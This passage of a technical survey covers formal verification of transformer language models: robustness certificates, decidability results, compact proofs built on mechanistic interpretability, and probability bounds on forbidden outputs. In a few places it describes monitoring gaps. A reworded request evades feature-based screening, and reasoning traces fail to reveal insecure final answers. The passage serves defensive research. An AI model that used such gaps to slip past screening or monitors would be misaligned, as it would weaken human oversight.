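| Huang and colleagues | 3 layers, vectors of 256 | One word | Average radius 3% to 9% larger | Up to 100 s per radius tried, against 21 s |
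| Liu and colleagues | 6 layers, vectors of 512 | One word | Radius up to 3.6 times as large | 11 to 16 min per search, against 8 to 11 s |
| Liu and colleagues | TinyBERT, 4 layers, vectors of 312 | One word | Radius up to about 2.7 times as large | 3 to 5 min per search, against 2 to 4 s |
| Zhang and colleagues | BERT-tiny, vectors of 128 | Every entry of every vector, by 0.002 | 95% of labels unchanged | 0.7 s |
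| Zhang and colleagues | GPT-2, 124 million parameters | Every entry of every vector, by 0.002 | 40% of next tokens unchanged | About 18 s for the 20 likeliest tokens |

Huang and colleagues tested 60 words in restaurant and business reviews and 50 in film reviews. For three-layer networks, using straight-line distance, the average certified radius rose from 0.130 to 0.142 for the restaurant and business reviews and from 0.271 to 0.279 for the film reviews. They state in their introduction that the method verifies 85% of the instances that existing methods cannot, but their experiments show only that it certified a larger radius than the 2020 method in more than 85% of cases. Each search tried about 15 radii, so finding the limit for one word could take 25 minutes. They left out tests that changed more than three words because the certified radius would have been too small to compare methods.

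Liu and colleagues ran 1,400 searches on ten networks and found that tuning the bounds helped more in the deeper ones. With one layer, their results were close to those of the 2020 method, and the largest gains came with six layers. The figure of 3.6 is the best case, not the average. Products are only one source of error. In a small test on a three-layer network with a fixed radius, tuning the product bounds improved the computed margin by 0.5% on average, while a better softmax bound that Wei and colleagues published in 2023 improved it by 1.2%. Using both improved it by 1.6%.

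GPT-2 is by far the largest network in the table, but the results for it and for BERT-tiny are not proofs in the sense that the first three rows are. Zhang and colleagues replace the network's layers with a linear approximation around the original text and must then allow for the approximation's error. They have a formula that bounds this error soundly. The reported results instead estimate it from samples and multiply by a safety factor, 1.5 for BERT-tiny and 2 for GPT-2. A search for counterexamples found none. The sound formula would probably certify much less, since on a small four-layer network it gave an error at least 75 times as large as the sampled estimate. (The same techniques can certify which tokens an attention head attends to, and some of those results for the first layer are strict proofs.)

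The 40% figure for GPT-2 comes from 50 texts. In 45 of them, the most likely next token stayed ahead of the next 19, but a cruder bound on the other 50,000 or so tokens reduced that count to 20. GPT-2 is small by current standards; the Llama model behind one of the guardrail classifiers has about 65 times as many parameters.

The input regions are also small. Zhang and colleagues calculate that a change of 0.001 to 0.002 is 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest different token, so the original is the only actual text in the region. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their regions may also contain few meaningful words. They suggest combining their verifier with regions built from real variants of a sentence, like Casadio and colleagues' boxes.

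### The number of prompts

A claim that a language model never does something would have to cover every prompt it might receive. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the number of prompts exactly 20 tokens long is

$$50{,}000^{20} \approx 10^{94}.$$

Trying all of these prompts at a billion per second would take about $3 \times 10^{77}$ years. Most are gibberish, but an attacker could still use them. Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026) note in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* that a verifier that can only run the model must, in the worst case, try every prompt, because the last one could be the only one that makes the model break the rule.

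Even a far more ambitious robustness certificate would cover a tiny share of this space. Suppose a verifier proved that a model behaves well on a 20-token prompt when any or all of the tokens can vary, with five options at each position. The proof would cover about $10^{14}$ prompts, far more than anyone could test, but only one in $10^{80}$ of the total.

A verifier that uses the weights can avoid trying prompts one at a time, and a sound bound for all prompts is easy to compute. GPT-2 normalises its final vectors before it scores the next token, so the limit of 27.7 on each entry gives a finite range for every token's score, whatever the prompt. But this range depends only on the final normalisation and the weights that follow it. It would stay the same if someone replaced all the earlier layers, so it cannot show whether those layers make the model safe. It is harder to compute bounds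 that cover a large set of prompts and are tight enough to prove something about this particular model.

Agarwal and colleagues propose replacing the transformer with a weighted automaton, a simpler model that moves between a finite number of states and is easier to analyse. Their conversion applies to a transformer with one attention layer and only approximates it. The conversion starts from a table with a row and a column for every text up to a chosen length. With 50,000 tokens and a limit of two tokens, the table would already have 2.5 billion rows and as many columns.

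### When verification is decidable

A problem is decidable if some program always finishes with the right answer. For transformers, researchers usually study networks that accept or reject texts, and ask whether a given network accepts any text at all. If "accept" means that a rule has been broken, the answer "no" is a proof of safety. Whether this problem is decidable depends on the length of the texts, the precision of the arithmetic and the type of attention.

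With unlimited length and precision, it is undecidable even for very simple transformers. Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues (2025), in *The Counting Power of Transformers*, prove this for softmax attention with two attention layers and no information about the order of the tokens. Such a network can count tokens and compare polynomials of the counts. For example, it can accept a text exactly when the number $x$ of a's and the number $y$ of b's satisfy

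$$x^2 = 2y^2 + 1.$$

The network would accept "aaabb", because $9 = 8 + 1$. It accepts some text exactly when the equation has a solution in whole numbers. In 1970, Yuri Matiyasevich completed the proof that no program can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether such a solution exists, so no program can decide, for every transformer, whether it accepts some text.

Limiting precision does not always make the satisfiability problem decidable. Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024), in *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, study hard attention, which divides all the weight equally among the tokens with the highest score. They prove that the problem is undecidable when the network also receives sufficiently detailed information about each token's position, even if the number of bits used for each value grows only with the logarithm of the text's length.

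The same paper identifies two restrictions that make the problem decidable: a maximum text length and fixed-width arithmetic, in which every number has the same fixed number of bits. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) adds a case with unlimited text length and exact fractions, where each position attends to exactly one other position. The table summarises the results.

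| Text length | Precision | Attention | Accepts any text? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | Unlimited | Softmax, two layers, no positions | Undecidable |
| Unlimited | Grows with the logarithm of the length | Hard, detailed positions | Undecidable |
| Unlimited | Fixed width | Softmax or hard, repeating position codes | Decidable, in NEXPTIME |
| Unlimited | Fixed width | General, any position codes | Decidable, NEXPTIME-hard |
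| Unlimited | Exact fractions or fixed width | One position at a time | Decidable, EXPSPACE-complete |
| At most $n$ tokens | Any computable | Any computable | Decidable, NP-complete or NEXPTIME-complete |

NEXPTIME is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in exponential time, and EXPSPACE is the class of problems it can solve with an exponential amount of memory. The problem in the last row is NP-complete if its size is measured by $n$, and NEXPTIME-complete if measured by the number of digits in $n$. Both results assume that the class of networks includes those with hard attention and detailed positions.

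Bergsträßer and colleagues explain the EXPSPACE result by showing that a small transformer can check the steps of a very large counter. They construct networks whose size grows polynomially with a number $n$, but whose shortest accepted text has at least $2^{2^n}$ tokens. For $n = 5$ that is over 4 billion tokens, and for $n = 6$ about $10^{19}$. Checking whether two such transformers accept the same texts is also EXPSPACE-complete. Some restrictions on which positions the network may attend to, and on how it breaks ties, lower the complexity of finding an accepted text to NEXPTIME.

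Deployed language models have a maximum input length and fixed-width arithmetic, so verifying a single forward pass is decidable. With a limit of $n$ tokens, the problem can belong to the same complexity class as verifying an ordinary ReLU network, though the instances are far larger. The undecidability results also do not rule out over-approximation, which is incomplete but may still prove useful properties of particular networks.

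*Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs* (Jiang, Hague and colleagues, 2026) studies C-RASP, a small programming language that captures much of what transformers can learn to compute. One C-RASP program recognises correctly nested brackets by keeping a count of each kind. It accepts a text if the closing brackets never outnumber the opening ones and the two counts are equal at the end. No tool can decide for every C-RASP program whether it accepts any text at all. But Jiang and colleagues were able to verify some programs by translating them into a language for embedded systems, which existing verifiers can check. Finding a program from examples and verifying it took at most 300 seconds in total per benchmark. The proofs apply to these short programs, and existing translations from transformers to C-RASP work only for certain idealised networks.

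## Proofs that use an explanation of the network's mechanism

A C-RASP program that counts brackets is easy to verify because its few lines show what it does. A trained transformer may follow an equally simple procedure, but nobody can see that from a list of its weights. Mechanistic interpretability tries to reverse-engineer a network's computation into a procedure people can understand. A verifier that is given this procedure may be able to skip most of the arithmetic. For the two-input network described earlier, linear bounds gave an upper limit of 1.5, but anyone who recognises that the network returns the larger of its inputs can see that the limit is 1.

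An explanation of a real network usually leaves something out, so a proof that relies on one must also bound whatever is missing.

### Finding the largest of four numbers

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues tested the idea in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), using small transformers that read four whole numbers between 0 and 63 and return the largest. Each transformer has one attention layer with a single head, and no ReLU part or normalisation. The team trained 151 of them from different random starting weights. On average, they answer correctly on 99.92% of the $64^4$ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs.

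The specification is a lower limit on accuracy, the share of all possible inputs that a network answers correctly. It covers every input but allows some wrong answers. A typical network gets 0.08% of the inputs wrong, or about 13,000, so the stronger claim that it is always right would be false.

In these networks, the attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the next smaller one and copies what it attends to. So if the input contains one 50 and three 49s, the 50 gets just over half of the attention. The order of the numbers hardly matters.

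The brute-force proof runs the network on every input, without using any explanation of how the network works. It gives the exact accuracy but takes about $2^{47}$ (140 trillion) operations.

A shorter proof uses the fact that the head's output is a weighted average. Take the input 20, 50, 30, 10. The proof treats the 50 separately because it is the right answer, and the 10 because the network answers at the last position. If the network is right whenever the other positions hold only 20s, 50s and 10s, and also whenever they hold only 30s, 50s and 10s, then it is right on the mixture too. The proof therefore only has to check inputs with at most three different numbers, assuming the least favourable order for each. The number of these inputs grows with the cube of the vocabulary size, so Gross and colleagues call this the cubic proof. It takes about four million times fewer operations than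 brute force and still proves an accuracy of 95.3%.

Proofs that use the whole explanation are even shorter. Numbers far below the maximum get almost no attention, so the proof can treat them as a group and assume the worst case for what the head copies from them.

| Proof | Operations | Accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | $2^{47}$ | 99.92% |
| Cubic | $2^{25}$ | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% |
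| Sub-cubic, without the averaging step | $2^{21}$ | 34.9% |

The averaging step deals with another case of the $x - x$ problem. To save work, the sub-cubic proof finds the worst case of each contribution to the output separately and adds the results. Suppose one contribution is $10y$ and the other is $-10y + z$, where $y$ is 0 or 1 and $z$ lies between −0.1 and 0.1. Their sum is $z$, which is never below −0.1, but adding the separate minimums gives −10.1. The proof avoids this by moving the average of the second contribution, $-10y$, into the first before taking minimums. Gross and colleagues knew where to do this because their explanation showed which quantities barely vary.

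The savings in computation increase with the length of the input. Each extra number multiplies the number of inputs brute force must check by 64, so with 20 numbers there would be about $10^{36}$. The number of operations in the cubic proof grows only with the square of the length, so 20 numbers would take roughly 25 times as many as four.

The tightness of the bound also depended on how accurate the explanation was. Some of the short proofs assume that a single pattern accounts for all the attention scores. Among proofs of the same length, the bound tended to be tighter for networks that fit this assumption more closely. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore treats compact proofs as a way to evaluate mechanistic explanations, however researchers found them.

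### Small errors that add up

In these networks, the main pattern in the attention scores is about 620 times as strong as the next one. The rest looks like noise, and the proof has to assume that this noise has the worst possible effect.

This works as long as the noise enters the proof only once. But the scores come from multiplying several matrices, and Gross and colleagues tried to save more work by simplifying each matrix separately. Each simplification introduced a small error. When they assumed these errors combined in the worst way, the total was orders of magnitude larger than the true error, and the accuracy bound became worthless. They could avoid this only by multiplying out the full matrices, the work they were trying to save. They suspect there is often no short explanation of why noise doesn't build up in a network. One remedy they suggest is to estimate what typically happens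 instead of assuming the worst, but the result would no longer be a proof.

Several layers make this harder. Let $K_l$ be the most by which layer $l$ can magnify a difference in its input, and $\delta_l$ the error that the explanation adds at that layer. The total error $\varepsilon_l$ after the layer then satisfies

$$\varepsilon_l \le K_l\,\varepsilon_{l-1} + \delta_l.$$

Zhang and colleagues calculated that the layers of a four-layer toy transformer can magnify an error by at most 20.3, 9.4, 11.6 and 25.7 times. Multiplying these limits gives a maximum growth of about 57,000-fold for an error at the input, although the real growth is probably far smaller.

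*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) uses this inequality in a general recipe for compact proofs. Previously, researchers had to write a new proof by hand for each network and task. In principle, the recipe can turn any crosscoder into a proof about the model it describes. A crosscoder is a separately trained network that represents the activations in many layers at once as a combination of a few features from a learned list. For a 33-million-parameter language model that writes children's stories, the bounds were informative for a single ReLU-style layer but not for the whole model.

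One source of error is that several features usually act on the same neuron, but the proof works best when one dominates. In an ordinary crosscoder, the strongest feature accounted for 30% of the total on average. A penalty during training raised this to 80%, while the crosscoder's error in reproducing the activations rose by about 20%. The paper also describes earlier work by Wu and colleagues on networks that learn group operations, a kind of abstract arithmetic. A more detailed explanation of these networks gave them a tighter bound without a longer proof.

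A learned list of features may also describe the model poorly. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) gives an example in which the features active on a request describe cultivating a pathogen. After a small change of wording, the active features describe workplace culture instead, so someone who screened requests by their features would let the reworded request through.

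They then used a verifier to bound how much such a description can differ from the layer it describes when synonyms replace words. For one layer of GPT-2, training the description using the verifier's bounds cut the proven error bound by about 90%, but only two or three of the 20 strongest features provably stayed active. Part of the instability comes from GPT-2 itself, whose predicted next token changed in 21% of cases when a single word was replaced by a synonym. The proofs cover one layer at a time because the verifier could not track the set of altered sentences through the whole model.

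Explaining an agent's behaviour would be harder still. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), most methods for finding circuits (the parts of a network that jointly perform a task) explain how a model produces one particular token. Behaviour that spans many tokens remains difficult to explain.

### Certified claims about attention heads

Researchers often describe an attention head by what it attends to in a few example texts. Zhang and colleagues ask whether that description still holds when the vectors representing the text change slightly. They try to certify that the head still attends most to the same token, that chosen tokens keep at least a given share of the attention, or that the concentration of the attention stays within a given range.

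The verifier can ignore softmax when certifying which token gets the most attention, because softmax preserves the order of the scores. For every other token, the verifier computes an upper bound on that token's score minus the leading token's score. If every bound is negative, the leading token gets the most attention everywhere in the region.

The best-known example from Zhang and colleagues concerns two heads in GPT-2's first layer, numbered 0.1 and 0.10. Kevin Wang and colleagues had earlier labelled both as duplicate-token heads, meaning that when a word appears a second time, they attend to its first appearance. Zhang and colleagues wrote 60 sentences in which a name appears twice and let every entry of every vector change by up to 0.0005. They could certify head 0.10 on all 60 sentences, but head 0.1 on only one.

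This difference was already partly visible from inspecting single inputs, although the paper describes it as invisible that way. On the unaltered sentences, head 0.10 showed the expected pattern all 60 times and head 0.1 only 36 times. The method could prove at most one of those 36 cases stable. A failed proof doesn't show that the attention really shifts, but most of the failures are probably real, because the bounds for this layer are close to exact. Across all 12 heads on another set of texts, the method certified 70.2% of cases at a change of 0.001, close to the 72.7% that attacks failed to disturb. Head 0.10 is not very stable either, since it passed 95% of the time at 0.001 and never at 0.002.

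Stability also doesn't mean that a head is important. In a toy model with two heads, the head with the more stable attention was less useful, because the task required attention to follow a marked token. Zhang and colleagues repeated this experiment with 20 sets of starting weights, removing one head each time. Average accuracy under attack was 84.5% when they removed the more stable head, compared with 78.5% when they chose the head by a standard measure of sensitivity.

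To certify heads in later layers, the verifier must first enclose every output the earlier layers can produce. Zhang and colleagues do this with the linear approximation described earlier, keeping the directions of change that matter most and putting the rest into an error term. The table shows how often they could certify that the most-attended token stays the same, and how often random sampling and attacks failed to change it.

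| Model and layer | Texts | Allowed change | Certified | Survived attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, first layer | 5 | 0.001 | 70.2% | 72.7% |
| GPT-2, second layer | 5 | 0.001 | 47.9% | 78.1% |
| GPT-2, third layer | 1 | 0.001 | 27.1% | 62.5% |
| GPT-2 medium, second layer | 3 | 0.0005 | 41.1% | 90.9% |
| GPT-2 medium, second layer | 3 | 0.001 | 13.5% | 83.1% |

GPT-2 medium has 355 million parameters and 24 layers, and each text took about 45 minutes. Zhang and colleagues attribute much of the gap between the last two columns to the approximation, which kept only 128 of 8,192 directions. Keeping more directions would tighten the bounds but take longer.

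### Sampled errors and the meaning of "sound"

All the results in the table beyond the first layer depend on an estimated error. Zhang and colleagues measure how much the linear approximation changes at 30 points in the region and base the error term on the largest change. The true error may be larger between those points, so the method is not sound and can certify a false property.

In tests of GPT-2's next-token predictions, Zhang and colleagues multiplied a similar estimate by a safety factor of 1.5, and attacks overturned two of the certificates. When they raised the factor to 2, the attacks overturned none. But they chose 2 because it passed these tests, so the tests are only weak evidence that it is large enough for other texts.

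The paper argues that the method remains sound because a rigorous formula for the error always gives a larger value than the estimate. This doesn't follow, because the estimate can be below both a valid upper limit and the true error. In one case on the four-layer toy network, the formula gave 249 and the estimate was 0.22, so the true error could be hundreds of times larger than the estimate and still be within the formula's limit. The certificates aren't statistical bounds either, since the estimate has no stated confidence level.

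Some first-layer results don't use this estimate but have a different problem. At an allowed change of 0.005, the method certified in 85.4% of cases that GPT-2's heads keep enough attention on a chosen token. Attacks left the property intact in only 44.8% of cases. If both figures describe the same cases, at least 40% of them have a false certificate. The paper reports that attacks succeeded in certified cases, but elsewhere it states that all its certificates are sound. The GPT-2 results for the most-attended token don't have this contradiction.

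In *BlockCert*, Andric (2025) uses the word "certificate" for evidence about a chosen set of prompts, and states clearly that it is not a guarantee for all inputs. BlockCert builds a replacement for each layer of a transformer, runs both versions on those prompts, and records how much their outputs differ. It also records digital fingerprints of the files so that anyone can repeat the measurement. The replacements in the published experiments copy the original layers' weights, so a close match shows that two programs do the same arithmetic, but not that anyone has found a simpler explanation.

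BlockCert also includes a theorem, similar to the inequality above, about how errors build up across layers. Andric verified the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The theorem assumes that each replacement stays within a certain error on every input. For the language model TinyLlama, Andric used errors measured on the chosen prompts, so the theorem doesn't provide a guarantee for that model.

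### Rules and proofs written by AI

Much of the work in these projects requires experts, but AI can increasingly do it. In *Cost-Driven Synthesis of Sound Abstract Interpreters* (Gu, Singh and Singh, 2025), language models write bounding rules for nonlinear functions, and a solver tries to prove that each rule is sound for every possible input range. If a rule fails, the solver returns a counterexample, and the model tries again using the counterexample and a score for how badly the rule failed.

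One of the functions was HardSigmoid, which is 0 below −3, 1 above 3, and a straight line in between. One model generated a rule that used the line between the function's endpoints as both the upper and the lower bound. This rule is unsound. For example, on the range from −4 to 4, the line is at 0.875 when the input is 3, but the function is at 1. Later attempts corrected the mistake. GPT-5 produced a sound rule without counterexamples, although no earlier work had given a DeepPoly rule for HardSigmoid that was sound on every range.

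The solver was meant to catch unsound rules, but it could not handle three smoother functions, so Gu and colleagues checked the rules for those by hand. One of the three was GELU, which GPT-2 and many other transformers use in place of ReLU. The paper describes GELU as always rising, and takes its values at the two ends of a range as the lower and upper limits. But GELU falls to about −0.17 near −0.75 before it rises. On the range from −2 to 0, the rule as described gives a lower limit of about −0.05, which is unsound because GELU goes below it.

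By late 2026, AI could produce far more difficult proofs. OpenAI reported in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026) that its models had proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about waves. They found the proof on 18 October and had a Lean version the next day. Scott Aaronson described in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) how Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP in November. This algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP had been open since the late 1970s, and both proofs have Lean versions.

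These systems could probably do much of the work that Gross and colleagues did by hand. But mathematicians had stated both conjectures precisely decades before anyone proved them, while many harms that people want to rule out in a language model still have no precise statement. If an AI system proposes one, a proof checker cannot confirm that it describes the intended harm.

The statement to be proved must also be true. No prover can show that GPT-2 always predicts the same token after a synonym replaces a word, because GPT-2 sometimes predicts a different one. A better prover might find a counterexample sooner, which would help repair the model but would not make it safe.

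Even a true statement may have no proof short enough to write down or check. The NP-completeness result for ReLU networks implies that if every network that meets its specification had a proof of reasonable length, the complexity classes NP and co-NP would be the same. Most complexity theorists believe they are different. If they are, some safe networks have only impractically long proofs, and even a more capable prover cannot find shorter ones. This is a worst-case result, and networks trained for useful tasks may have much shorter proofs. For the networks that find the largest of four numbers, nobody knows whether a proof as short as the sub-cubic ones could establish an accuracy of 99%. An AI system could search for such a proof and for a better explanation to base it on.

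## Certificates for text and actions chosen by a language model

The transformer verifiers described earlier bound a single forward pass, in which a language model scores candidates for the next token. To write an answer, the model picks a token, adds it to the text, and runs again, repeating this until it picks an end token. If the model controls an agent, software then carries out the action the text describes, and the outcome goes into the next prompt. A certificate for an answer or a course of action has to cover all these passes together.

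### How the possibilities multiply

Suppose a verifier bounds the scores for the first token and rules out all but five candidates. It must then follow all five, because each one gives the network a different text to continue. If five candidates remain at each of 20 positions, the number of continuations is

$$5^{20} \approx 10^{14}.$$

Checking them all at a thousand per second would take about 3,000 years, and 20 tokens make only a sentence or so.

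A verifier for a vehicle can avoid much of this branching by merging cases. If a car might steer slightly left or slightly right, one box can enclose both new positions, and the analysis continues from that box. Words are harder to merge because a box around the vectors for five different words is far larger than the regions that current verifiers can handle. For GPT-2, those regions contained no text other than the original.

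Another problem is that language models usually pick each token at random. They divide the scores by a number called the temperature, then turn them into probabilities with softmax, the formula that attention uses for its weights. A lower temperature favours high scores more strongly. Softmax is built from exponentials, which are never zero, so every token has some chance at every step. At a temperature of 1, a token that scores 20 below the highest-scoring token has a probability of at most about two in a billion. The probability of a whole text is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it is positive too. Rounding aside, the claim that a model never produces a given text is therefore false under ordinary sampling, whatever the text and prompt.

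Developers can make it impossible for a language model to produce certain texts by restricting how it picks tokens. Greedy decoding always takes the token with the highest score, so each prompt has exactly one answer. Top-$k$ sampling chooses only among the $k$ most likely tokens. Software can also set the probability of specific tokens to zero, which rules out every text that contains them, but not other ways of expressing the same meaning. Without such a restriction, a certificate can only bound the probability of a forbidden text, for example by showing that it appears in fewer than one answer in a million.

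### Four kinds of guarantee

| Guarantee | What it establishes | What it covers | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over-approximation of all behaviours | No forbidden outcome can occur | Every input in a region | Loose bounds and branching |
| Exact enumeration | The exact probability of a forbidden outcome | Every state the agent can reach in a modelled environment | The number of states |
| Sound limits on output probability | The probability of a forbidden text lies between two numbers | Usually one prompt | The length of the answer |
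| Statistical bound | The failure rate is below some figure, with a stated confidence | Inputs drawn in the same way as the trials | Rare failures and adversaries |

Over-approximation worked for Airbus's software and for small controllers. It is impractical with current bounds for a language model that writes whole answers, because the possible outputs branch too much, so researchers have mostly pursued the other three approaches.

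### Enumerating every state an agent can reach

An agent in a small enough world can be verified without bounding its network. In *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025) query the language model for its action in every state the agent can reach. Their tool describes the starting state in a prompt, reads an action from the model's answer, and uses the rules of the environment to list every state that could follow. It repeats this for each new state until no new ones appear. A program called a probabilistic model checker then uses the finished list to calculate the exact probability of ever reaching a forbidden state.

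The method treats the model as a black box, so the size of the network affects only the running time. But the agent must be memoryless, meaning that it sees only the current state. The model must also give the same answer every time it receives the same prompt. Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb ensured this by fixing the seeds of the random number generator, because they could not access the token probabilities through their software. Each result therefore applies to the model with one seed, and another seed might lead to different actions.

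The experiments compared five open models, with about 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, to small networks in three simple environments. The small networks were trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error) in the same environment. The table gives the probability of failure, with the number of states reached in brackets.

| Policy | Taxi runs out of fuel | Agent falls through the ice | Trader goes bankrupt |
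|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 0 (6) | 0.98 (17) | No result after 5 hours |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1 (11) | 0.97 (17) | 0.15 (691) |
| Gemma 3n E4B | 1 (11) | 0.96 (17) | 0 (48) |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0 (11) | 0.96 (17) | 0 (94) |
| Mistral 7B | 1 (11) | 0 (4) | 0 (48) |
| Reinforcement learning | 0 (252) | 0.18 (14) | 0 (130) |

Mistral's policy seems to be by far the safest in the frozen lake environment, but it never reaches the goal. The lake is a 4 × 4 grid with four holes, and the agent has to cross from one corner to the opposite one. It moves in the intended direction only a third of the time and otherwise slips to one side. Mistral's policy visits exactly four squares and never falls in. Under these rules, the only policy that can do this is to try to move up, off the top edge of the grid, at every step, which makes the agent slide back and forth along the top row forever.

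Any policy that can reach the goal on this map also has some chance of falling in, so a policy with zero risk never reaches the goal. The reinforcement-learning policy's 18% risk is about the lowest possible for an agent that keeps trying to cross. The taxi results have a similar weakness. The prompts contained an instruction to reach a petrol station but nothing about passengers, and none of the language models visited more than 11 states, compared with 252 for the trained network. An agent can satisfy most safety properties by doing nothing, so a useful certificate also needs a reach property, such as a minimum probability of getting to the goal. The same model checker could have calculated the probability of reaching the goal from the same list of states.

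Waiting for the models' answers took up almost all the running time. Llama took about a second per state in the trading environment. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, took more than four hours for the 17 states of the lake environment. These models are small, and their low scores don't show how well current models would do. The number of states is a more lasting limit, because an office agent's state includes its files, its inbox and everything it has read, and no program can list all the forms these might take.

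### Simpler machines fitted to a model

A verifier would have fewer states to check if it could treat many texts as one. A finite automaton does this by having a fixed number of states and moving between them as it reads each token. *Learning Deterministic Weighted Automata with Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2019) extracts such automata from recurrent networks, an older type of language model, by comparing the network's next-token probabilities after different texts. The comparison allows a small tolerance, so the automaton's probabilities can be higher or lower than the network's. The automaton is therefore not an over-approximation, and a proof about it does not apply to the network without a separate limit on the difference.

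Agarwal and colleagues, whose conversion for transformers with one attention layer came up earlier, do derive limits on the error. They also propose a test that uses samples to decide whether a black-box model's outputs are close to those of a given automaton. But the number of samples it needs grows almost in proportion to the number of possible texts. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and texts of at most two tokens, the test would need on the order of a hundred million samples. They have not yet tried the approach on a real transformer.

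*Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) fits small automata to recorded agent runs and uses them to predict an agent's next step, predict failures, and stop failing runs early. This takes milliseconds and needs no access to the model. However, the automata leave out any step that appears in none of the recordings, so this method cannot prove that an agent will never take such a step.

### Sound limits on probability for one prompt

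A forward pass gives the exact probability of every possible next token. A program can therefore explore the tree of continuations and keep a running account of their probabilities, with the help of an oracle, a rule or classifier that decides whether a finished text is forbidden. Let $V$ be the total probability of the forbidden texts found so far, and $U$ the total probability of everything not yet explored or judged. The true probability $P$ of a forbidden answer then satisfies

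$$V \le P \le V + U.$$

Suppose a model refuses a request with probability 0.70, gives one particular forbidden answer with probability 0.20, and spreads the remaining 0.10 over texts that the program hasn't explored. The probability of a forbidden answer is then between 0.20 and 0.30. Limits computed this way are sound at every stage, so the program can stop at any time, and exploring further can only narrow them.

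*Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) explored only the most likely tokens at each step. In some tests, it kept adding tokens until they covered 80% of the probability or there were 15 of them. Continuing a short phrase by five tokens with Mistral 7B produced about 260,000 states and took over 13 hours. If the program keeps exactly 80% of the probability at every step, the continuations it explores cover only about a third of the total after five steps, because $0.8^5 \approx 0.33$. The resulting figures, such as how often the model's text leans towards male or female terms, are therefore only lower bounds.

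*Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* (Spieker, Gross and Gotlieb, 2026), a later paper by the same team, also reports the upper limit. The team studied a very small GPT-2 model that plans the steps for manufacturing a part. One version got every test part right with greedy decoding, but about 9% of its probability was on texts that the analysis had discarded as too unlikely to follow. For the version trained on the most data, this share was 2.6%. The analysis found no plan from that version with its steps in the wrong order, but Spieker and colleagues point out that this does not prove there are none, since the discarded texts could include some. They also analysed a model with 87 million parameters that writes chemical formulas. Even with a limit of 20 tokens, the analysis produced about 13,000 states per prompt.

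*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) made the search efficient enough for models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. Its branch-and-bound method always extends the unfinished text with the highest probability. Wadhwa and colleagues proved that no other order resolves every text above a given probability in fewer forward passes. They called a prompt risky if the probability of a forbidden answer was certainly above 10%, and safe if it was certainly 10% or less. BEAVER took about two minutes per prompt.

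The experiments used 300 prompts for each of three tasks, and each prompt wrapped a request in instructions designed to make the model misbehave. In the test for toxic text, BEAVER certified 142 prompts as safe and 54 as risky for Qwen3-4B, and left the rest undecided. For Llama-3.3-70B, it certified one as safe and 279 as risky. Across the five models, it found 7.6 times as many risky prompts as random sampling with the same budget. Random sampling often draws the same text again, which adds no new information.

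The limits are still too wide to certify rare failures. On the toxicity task, the gap between them averaged 21 to 39 percentage points, although the answers had at most 32 tokens. Length is the main reason. If a model gives each token of its most likely answer a probability of 0.8, a 32-token answer has a probability of about 0.0008, which is below the cut-off of 0.001 at which BEAVER stopped. If the most likely answer has 500 tokens with a probability of 0.98 each, its probability is about 0.00004, and a verifier would have to examine more than 12,000 answers to account for half of the total probability.

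Because models that reason before they answer produce much longer texts, Wadhwa and colleagues sampled the reasoning and computed sound limits only for the answer that followed. In up to 49% of the cases where the code drafted in the reasoning passed the security check, the final answer still had a certified chance of more than 10% of containing insecure code, a risk that reading the reasoning would not have revealed.

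All these limits are relative to the oracle, so they inherit any mistakes it makes. (*Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) instead treats uncertain judgements, such as whether a document contains personal data, as probabilities within a monitor.)

### Searching for unlikely answers

BEAVER starts with the most likely answers, but an aligned model's forbidden answers may be extremely unlikely. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) search for forbidden answers directly. They compare the model's activations on harmful and harmless example answers, and use the average difference as a direction that points towards harm. The search then favours texts that are fairly likely and far along this direction. The result is sound even if the direction is a poor guide, because the program counts only the forbidden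 texts it finds, each at its exact probability.

In one test, about 1,000 tokens of ordinary sampling from a Llama model with 3 billion parameters produced no forbidden answers. A standard statistical interval based on those samples put the probability of a forbidden answer between 0 and 5%. With the same number of tokens, the directed search proved that this probability was at least $6 \times 10^{-7}$ at a temperature of 0.8 and at least $4 \times 10^{-19}$ at a temperature of 0.2. Forbidden answers were therefore possible at both temperatures, even though the model chose only among its ten most likely tokens at each step.

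The method gives only a statistical upper limit. It can show that a prompt is unsafe but never that it is safe. Its forbidden answers were those containing a word from a short list, which is a crude measure of harm.

### A limit that holds for every prompt

A limit for one prompt does not apply when a user types a different one. Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs*, avoid this problem by adding a second, much smaller language model that does not receive the prompt. Developers train this guide model only on texts about the intended subject, such as medicine, so it gives texts on other subjects a very low probability.

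Let $L(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the main model answers prompt $x$ with text $y$, let $G(y)$ be the guide's probability for the same text, and let $N$ be its number of tokens. The system samples an answer from the main model and releases it only if

$$L(y \mid x) \le 2^{kN} G(y),$$

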